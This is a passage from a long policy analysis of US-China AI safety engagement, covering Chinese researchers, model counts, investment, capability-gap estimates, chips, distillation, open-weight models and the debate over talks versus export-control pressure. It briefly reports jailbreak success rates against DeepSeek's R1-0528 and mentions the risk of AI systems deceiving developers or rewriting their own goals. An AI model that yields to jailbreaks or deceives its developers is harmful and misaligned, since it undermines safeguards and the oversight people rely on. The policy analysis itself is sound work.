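The effect of such contact on safety in China is less clear. Most of these researchers work on American models, so persuading them to take severe risks seriously mainly helps American safety. It affects Chinese laboratories if the researchers return to China or stay in touch with colleagues there. Few return, but those who do often take senior positions. Of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. A researcher who learned at Google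 to test models for dangerous abilities could bring that experience to a Chinese laboratory, but none of these studies examined whether returnees do so.

Meeting Chinese researchers while they are abroad works least well for companies like DeepSeek, where more than half of the authors have no recorded career outside China. An American fellowship will miss most of them, and few foreign researchers work in China and could get to know them there. Reaching them would mean working in Chinese through Chinese universities, companies or conferences, and starting with students.

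A safety organisation that asked Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories to act as go-betweens could also expose them to suspicion in the United States and, if they are Chinese citizens, to China's exit rules on their next visit home. Inviting them to do safety research on the same terms as anyone else carries much less of that risk.

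## China's AI models, companies, chips and investment

Companies rather than universities build most of China's strongest AI models. Several of the best-known figures on their models, chips and investment are easy to misread.

### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) first gave the United States 50 notable models for 2025 and China 30, using a copy of Epoch's list from 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's website now gives 59 and 35, because Epoch keeps adding models to its list, including old ones. Both countries' totals rose by about 17%, so the ratio stayed at about 1.7 to 1.

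Revisions can be much bigger than this. The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The 2026 edition counts 50 and 30 for 2025 and describes this as a fall from the year before. The revised totals for 2024 must therefore be above 50 and 30, so China's count for that year has at least doubled since it was first published. A reader comparing the two editions would conclude that Chinese output doubled in 2025, but it fell according to Epoch's list.

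### Investment

The widest gap between the two countries is in private investment. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026). Most of the difference comes from generative AI, where the ratio was about 110 to 1 ($163.6 billion to $1.5 billion). In the rest of AI it was about 11 to 1. A few very large deals account for much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year.

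These figures come from the data company Quid, which counts deals such as venture capital rounds for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. This misses much of the money behind Chinese AI. Government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to serve state priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding all of it to the $131.8 billion of private investment since 2013 gives about $316 billion, still well under half of the American private total of $757.3 billion. The sum leaves out state money since 2023, and in March 2025 China announced another $138 billion fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

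The private investment figures also leave out stock market listings. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, valued at $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). At that valuation, a company can raise a great deal of money without a venture capital round.

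China's largest technology groups, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, can pay for AI out of their profits, and funding databases don't record that spending. Google can do the same, and it reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. Counting companies' own spending would raise China's total but probably widen its dollar gap with the United States.

The six leading Chinese companies together bring in about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free.

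### The 2.7% gap

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". The evidence is a 2.7% difference in March 2026 on Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into chess-style ratings. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the two models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, rated 1,464.

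A percentage means very little on this scale, because only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted result. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model's chance of beating any other would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. Under the usual chess formula, the 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

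That probably understates the gap between the models, because tests of harder work show a larger one. Voters can tell which of two answers reads better, but few will check a long computer program or a difficult proof, and two models that both handle everyday questions well will split the votes. The votes could also exaggerate the American lead, for instance if most voters write in English and Chinese companies tune their models for Chinese speakers.

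Percentage gaps on other scales vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%.

The newest figures show that such percentages are unreliable. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the main index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, or 28% lower. About a week later, the research engineer Sebastian Raschka compared the same two models on an older Artificial Analysis index, which he keeps fixed to compare models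 over time. Claude scored 368 and Kimi scored 337, or 8% lower.

### The gap in months

Several groups now publish China's lag in months, which is easier to interpret. They estimate how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model of the day. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The model data end in December 2025.

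Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, was released in September 2025 with an Epoch score of 145.3. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models from April 2025, o4-mini (144.9) and o3 (146.8), which puts it about five months behind them. Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is unusually wide, at 140 to 153. The low end matches models from early 2025, and the high end is above the score of any model released by that September.

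Measuring how far Chinese models lag American ones takes some judgement, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model that scores just above or just below it, or fit trend lines to both countries' models and measure the gap between the lines. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines because the first two options overestimate or underestimate the lag.

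The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results with a statistical method from school testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of success on a task depends on the difference between the two.

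CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the Arena comparison in March, had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model CAISI tested, had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and its model did much worse on tests it had not reported, some of them private. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both models scored at least 96% on three public sets of competition mathematics problems, so these tests can no longer distinguish them. Private tests are also more trustworthy because developers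 can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

CAISI may be biased too. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the White House has directed it to evaluate Chinese models. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch's.

The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it overtook the leading American models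 in Arena's front-end web development tests. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world.

But Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on hacking tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By mid-September it had also dropped to ninth in the rankings, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

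The main estimates of the lag are below. Two cover only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's method to GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
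| CAISI, June 2026, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, at release in late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |

Raschka's figure is the lowest, possibly because his fixed index relies on older tests that no longer separate the best models well. All of the estimates use public release dates, which understate the American lead if American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the American lead to account for this, though that number is the writer's guess. A lag of about six months, give or take two, fits most of the evidence for 2026. Within a year, Chinese models will probably be able to do what the most capable American models can do now.

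### Chips and computing power

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and 449 in China. This count is a poor measure of computing power because a small server hall counts the same as a site with 100,000 AI chips. It also puts China behind Germany (529) and Britain (523), which both build far less AI than China.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

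US export controls are the main reason China has limited access to advanced AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China, and it has pressed allies to restrict sales of the machines that make them. The controls work because a few companies dominate production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

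China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which has a small but growing share of the world's AI computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip performs 17 to 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, depending on the kind of work. It also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. A company can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but this takes more electricity and networking equipment, and Huawei has to be able to make that many chips. Switching to Huawei also takes engineering work. DeepSeek, for example, is adapting the code libraries its models run on as it moves from Nvidia's CUDA software platform to Huawei's CANN.

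China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps China run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. Qian also thinks the shortage of chips and memory makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit. Their researchers have less computing power for trying out new ideas and earn roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay.

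Chinese companies have partly got around the controls by renting computing power abroad. The controls originally restricted where a chip could be shipped, so a company in Beijing could use Nvidia chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia without importing them. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres renting computing power to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has since delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Both reports are consistent with Chinese companies having rented a lot of computing power, but the evidence is early, since the delays have lasted only a few weeks.

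Smuggling is harder to measure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). If so, estimates based on legal sales and rentals somewhat understate China's computing power.

### Distillation

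IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, which is longer than its actual lead. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to make a model reason well. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

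In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. The Shanghai company MiniMax collected about 13 million of these, concentrating on coding. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges and the electronics company Xiaomi of harvesting customers' coding sessions. The same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

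If Anthropic identified the customers correctly, the number of exchanges indicates that the copying was large, but it doesn't measure how much the copying helped. IFP's figure of 6.5 months rests on little evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Chinese companies could also close the gap by being more efficient or by adopting ideas that American laboratories have published or shown to work. ChinaTalk adds that a company a few months behind may be able to buy the same specialised training data much more cheaply. It doubts that efficiency explains much, since laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and should find improvements at least as fast.

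American companies are now making distillation harder, which may show how much it has helped Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic estimates that this has cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software still needs to see the code and the actions the model takes, and a Chinese company can train on these. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some of them sell their users' conversations as training data.

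If the defences against distillation hold and the rental rules stay tight, Chinese models' lag should grow in 2027. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of nine months. If the lag instead stays at about six months, distillation probably helped Chinese developers less than IFP thinks.

### Open-weight models

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was the world's most capable open-weight model in late November 2026. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January.

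*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on the use of these models. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. To reduce the effect of automated software, it counts at most one download per user per day and ignores models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. For the whole period since June 2020, counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation, the shares were 6.3% for China and 27.5% for the United States.

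China's lead that year was narrow, and more than half of downloads were of models not assigned to any country. Unaffiliated users' models accounted for 33.8% of downloads, and those from international or online communities for 23.8%. Many of these are repackaged or adapted versions of other developers' models, so the download shares of both countries understate their developers' influence. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together made up 14.2 of China's 17.1 percentage points.

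Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. More recent evidence comes from El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, which reports that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

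Price is therefore a large part of the appeal. In a test by Bloomberg Businessweek, several models built the same online coffee shop, most of them without functional errors. The job cost $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did it for $4.35, so Chinese companies aren't alone in offering low prices.

China's lead in open models could shrink if American companies catch up or Chinese companies release fewer open models. The American company Thinking Machines Lab has released a small open model that matches Alibaba's on Artificial Analysis's index. Alibaba sells its larger Qwen 4 only as an online service, without publishing the weights. If other Chinese companies do the same, fewer dangerous capabilities will spread irreversibly, but foreign testers will need the companies' cooperation to examine their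 best models.

### The companies that decide

A handful of companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI in China. Six companies accounted for 26 of China's 30 notable models in Stanford HAI's first count for 2025: Alibaba had 11, DeepSeek four, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai three each, and MiniMax two. Tencent, which has more money than any of the start-ups, had none in Stanford's chart, but its recent hiring of a chief scientist from OpenAI suggests that it wants to catch up.

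When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. Xiaomi could join them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large businesses outside AI, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are young companies that specialise in it. Z.ai, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2019, now also has shareholders to satisfy.

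Each of these companies decides how to train its models, what to test before release and whether to publish the weights, within limits set by the Chinese state. A foreign safety organisation trying to influence a particular release would need to reach someone at one of about seven companies, or an official who regulates them.

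## The case for directing safety work toward China

Supporters of more safety work in China rarely give their whole argument in one place. Their articles, taken together, make a case with five steps:

1. Severe harm from AI can cross borders, so people everywhere have a stake in the safety of Chinese models.
2. China has many of the researchers and companies that could cause such harm or help prevent it.
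3. A safety standard that omits China leaves much of the risk in place and gives everyone else a reason not to comply.
4. Rival governments and companies won't coordinate on safety unless somebody works at it.
5. Few people do this work, so each additional person can add a lot.

The argument requires only that China be important enough to matter and neglected enough for an extra person to make a difference. It does not imply that a country should get safety work in proportion to its share of papers or models.

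### Harm, coordination and neglect

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Christina Knight and Scott Singer, Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites American government research on DeepSeek's R1-0528 as evidence of the danger. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so newer Chinese models may do better. Since users can alter an open-weight model, a company's decision to publish the weights probably matters more than how well it trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

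The step about standards is partly right. American companies build the most capable models, so a rule that bound only those companies would still cover new dangerous abilities when they first appear. But if an American company restricted access to a model with such an ability, a Chinese company could offer a model with the same ability as a free download within a year. Some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, also have to be worldwide, and Singer (2026) argues that the United States and China must lay the foundation for them.

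80,000 Hours argues that coordination needs help because reducing AI risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $10 billion in lost growth and save the world $30 billion in expected damage. The measure is worth taking for the world as a whole, but if only a fifth of the savings, $6 billion, went to that country, it would lose money by acting alone. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can solve such problems, but expects AI to be harder because governments and companies also want to be first.

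In October 2024, before the British foreign secretary visited China, Singer advised Britain to work with China on the few risks where the two governments' interests coincide. Singer (2024) wrote in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that no government wants a terrorist to be able to build a bioweapon easily, or a powerful AI system to deceive its developers. Britain had already invited China to its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where both countries signed a declaration with the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries. Singer proposed that Britain and China next plan jointly for AI emergencies, agree on safety requirements for risky models, and fund research into ways of checking developers' safety claims.

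80,000 Hours guessed in 2021 that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them, so fewer than 100, worked on coordination between China and the West. The field has almost certainly grown since, but even several hundred people would be few for a problem of this size. However, the field may be small because newcomers find it hard to get anything done, in which case another person would add little.

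Some former American officials support contact for a different reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described talks as "self-preservation" at an event in July 2026. Chu wanted to learn where Chinese AI was going and find vulnerabilities that the United States might exploit. This is an argument for intelligence-gathering as much as for safety, and it gives Chinese participants a reason to say less. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stays closer to the safety case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), arguing that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on grave risks.

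### Researchers or companies

Supporters also differ, usually without saying so, on why China matters. Some point to its researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Beijing conference by video link in June 2023 that China had some of the world's best AI talent. He said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, needed the best minds from everywhere (Zheng 2023, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*). 80,000 Hours also cites the prominence of Chinese AI research.

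Others base the case on China's AI companies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls engagement especially important because China develops and deploys some of the world's most advanced systems. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that American companies can't slow down alone because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have nearly as powerful models, which terrorists could use for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that both countries have an interest in overseeing the strongest open-weight models.

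The two arguments support different kinds of work. Altman's argument would hold even if China had no leading AI company, since a good idea about alignment is useful wherever it comes from. It supports fellowships and joint research, much of which could happen outside China. The argument based on China's companies supports contact with Chinese developers and their regulators.

The argument based on China's companies is stronger than the one based on its paper count, because a company's release can lead directly to harm, while a high paper count mostly reflects work in areas like computer vision. But China's success can also make it less willing to cooperate. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) argues that China might not agree to slow down, because the gap between the best models is narrow and China leads in citations and patents.

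### The claim that China will race ahead

Many American opponents of safety rules say the rules are pointless because China will race ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the same reasoning among people who want to slow down but believe that America can't unless China does, and that China won't.

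This reasoning makes it easy to confuse the prediction that China won't slow its AI development with the prediction that it won't accept safety rules. The first looks right for now. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the state on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But Gao also accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, asked for mandatory incident reporting and for China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

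Contact can test the claim further. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development and for tighter export controls on China. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) examined official statements and the wider Chinese discussion, and found that officials mostly attacked what Amodei had written about China and said little about slowing down. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in slowing development as one response.

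A reader relying on the official statements would have missed these views. But Sheehan and Zhuang don't say how many people held them, and those willing to talk to Washington researchers may be more sympathetic than their colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the wider mood as sceptical and say the community is "in no way embracing pacing".

Contact might also weaken the claim by making Chinese precautions visible. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume the worst. Officials can lie about their intentions, but whether they have thought seriously about a risk often becomes clear in a long technical discussion. The discussion can also confirm the pessimists' view. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips.

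Better information may not persuade everyone. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States could slow down more comfortably once it was further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Slowing American companies might not help China catch up, even if China refuses to cooperate. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because they gain from distillation and from following American methods. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But supporters of engagement who use this argument weaken their own claim that a standard needs China, because the United States has less need for an agreement if it can regulate alone.

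### Shared safety knowledge and the nuclear precedent

Safety knowledge is a public good, since one laboratory can use a testing method without leaving less of it for others. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. They can already read whatever American researchers publish. Engagement could add practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to run a dangerous experiment safely.

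The main worry is that some safety methods also make models more capable. RAND notes that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. RAND therefore prefers to share things like incident-reporting rules, where China has more practical experience than the United States. Sheehan would share more. For example, he says Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

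Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how to organise tests but keep the details secret. For example, a laboratory can measure whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound by giving some of them a chatbot and others only the published literature. The countries could compare security rules and harmless substitutes for the compound without revealing which prompts got the model to help.

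Knight and Singer, like RAND, cite the Cold War precedent of permissive action links, coded locks the United States developed to stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. RAND says the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Knight and Singer say only that American scientists shared information, which fits the history better. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, and American officials hoped Moscow would adopt the idea. The Soviet Union built its own devices. Close work between American and Russian weapons laboratories, including visits and help with securing nuclear material, came in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

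The precedent therefore supports telling a rival that a safeguard exists and roughly how it works, but it gives much less support to joint technical work between rivals. The analogy is also limited because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas safety work can make an AI model more capable. In addition, governments controlled all the weapons, while companies control most advanced AI models and users can remove the safeguards from any model they download.

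RAND adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped their countries cooperate, and that a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. Safer AI could likewise encourage armies to trust it with more dangerous jobs.

American cooperation with China on nuclear matters is a closer precedent. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in some of it, describes its history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science after the political opening of the early 1970s, and later on nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. China had started late and was eager to learn. Exchanges between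 the two countries' weapons laboratories were more fragile. They began in the mid-1990s and collapsed by the end of the decade, when Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### Whether outsiders have influence

China could be the most important country in AI and still be a poor place for outsiders to do safety work, because its size does not show whether they can change what its companies and officials do. Size might even reduce their influence, since a country with its own experts and money needs less foreign help. Sheehan, who favours engagement, expects each government to make the most important decisions at home, in its own interest. 80,000 Hours says it is highly uncertain how much anyone can improve coordination.

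Supporters reply with cases where outside pressure seems to have worked. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited. The Chinese government at first hailed the work, then punished him after an international outcry. Foreign bodies pressed China to adopt stricter ethical standards, according to Knight and Singer, and it banned unauthorised editing of embryos and set up a national ethics committee. But more than 100 Chinese scientists had condemned He within days, so the pressure was partly domestic. Limits on AI could also require China to give up far more than the embryo-editing ban did.

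The evidence from AI is less clear. Singer noted in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China since the Bletchley summit, and that senior officials had called for measures to prevent loss of human control. But AI models also improved quickly over the same period, which could have caused the growing concern without foreign influence. Sheehan says Chinese policy experts readily adapt American ideas, which suggests outsiders can influence China by publishing good proposals as well as by going there.

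80,000 Hours also argues that a small chance of a large effect can justify the work. It thinks the typical person in this field will have little impact. To have a large impact, a person would need to be in the right place at the right time, they would need good judgement, AI would have to matter as much as they expect, and coordination would have to be possible but not certain to happen anyway. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 16. 80,000 Hours still recommends the career to some people, partly because expertise on China is useful in other jobs.

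An opportunity for safety engagement might come suddenly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. RAND argues for building relationships with Chinese contacts now because foreigners who started looking for them only after an incident would probably be too late.

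## The case for narrow talks backed by pressure

China's strength in AI leads some analysts to put competition first and limit talks to a few shared dangers. McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, published just before the May 2026 Beijing summit, is the fullest statement of this view. McGuire led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

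McGuire accepts that China and the United States would both suffer if a terrorist used an AI model to build a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require them to cooperate. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States, and sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He therefore wants any dialogue to cover safety alone, with export controls off the agenda, while Washington tightens those controls as far as it can.

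The case rests on the claim that tighter controls would lengthen the American lead. A long lead would let American companies slow down for safety and still stay ahead. It would also give Beijing a reason to accept some limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. Without that pressure, China would gain little from a serious agreement, and talks would produce only statements.

### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

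McGuire's main evidence is the one round of official talks held under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours dialogue, gives nearly the same account and also opposes trading chips for safety promises. Supporters and sceptics of engagement disagree about how much a single meeting shows. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes the reply that China now pays more attention to AI's risks because the technology has improved so quickly since then.

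McGuire also points out that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

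China and the United States did agree in 2024 that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this sensible but doubts it can serve as a model, because he can't think of another military use of AI that both governments would give up.

### How much controls could widen the lead

McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the company released during the summit, gives a range of 12 to 24 months.

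The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling adds the same amount of time, each is worth roughly 3.25 months. McGuire says China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that 50-fold gap would be worth about 18 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which would be worth about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require about a 170-fold advantage.

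So McGuire's lower figure is plausible only if Chinese companies use almost no chips made outside China, including rented or smuggled ones, and get no help from distillation. The upper figure looks out of reach unless the United States also speeds up.

Experience with the controls so far is discouraging. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that a Chinese model roughly as good as GPT-4 had appeared more than a year after it. The lag is now about six months. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council, supported the controls in 2023 because he thought they might create a big American lead. He has since told The Wire China that they failed.

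Anthropic replies that loopholes are to blame. It cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, and a case where American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after they visited a large AI conference in Shanghai. Graylin thinks the controls place a real burden on Chinese companies, but that the companies have adapted to the shortage and further tightening will achieve less.

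Nobody has yet tried maximum pressure. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, none had reportedly shipped by late May because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases. This complicates the idea that Beijing comes to talks mainly for chips, since it turned down hundreds of thousands of them. However, the chips were second-tier and came with conditions, and Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad.

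### What a longer lead would be worth

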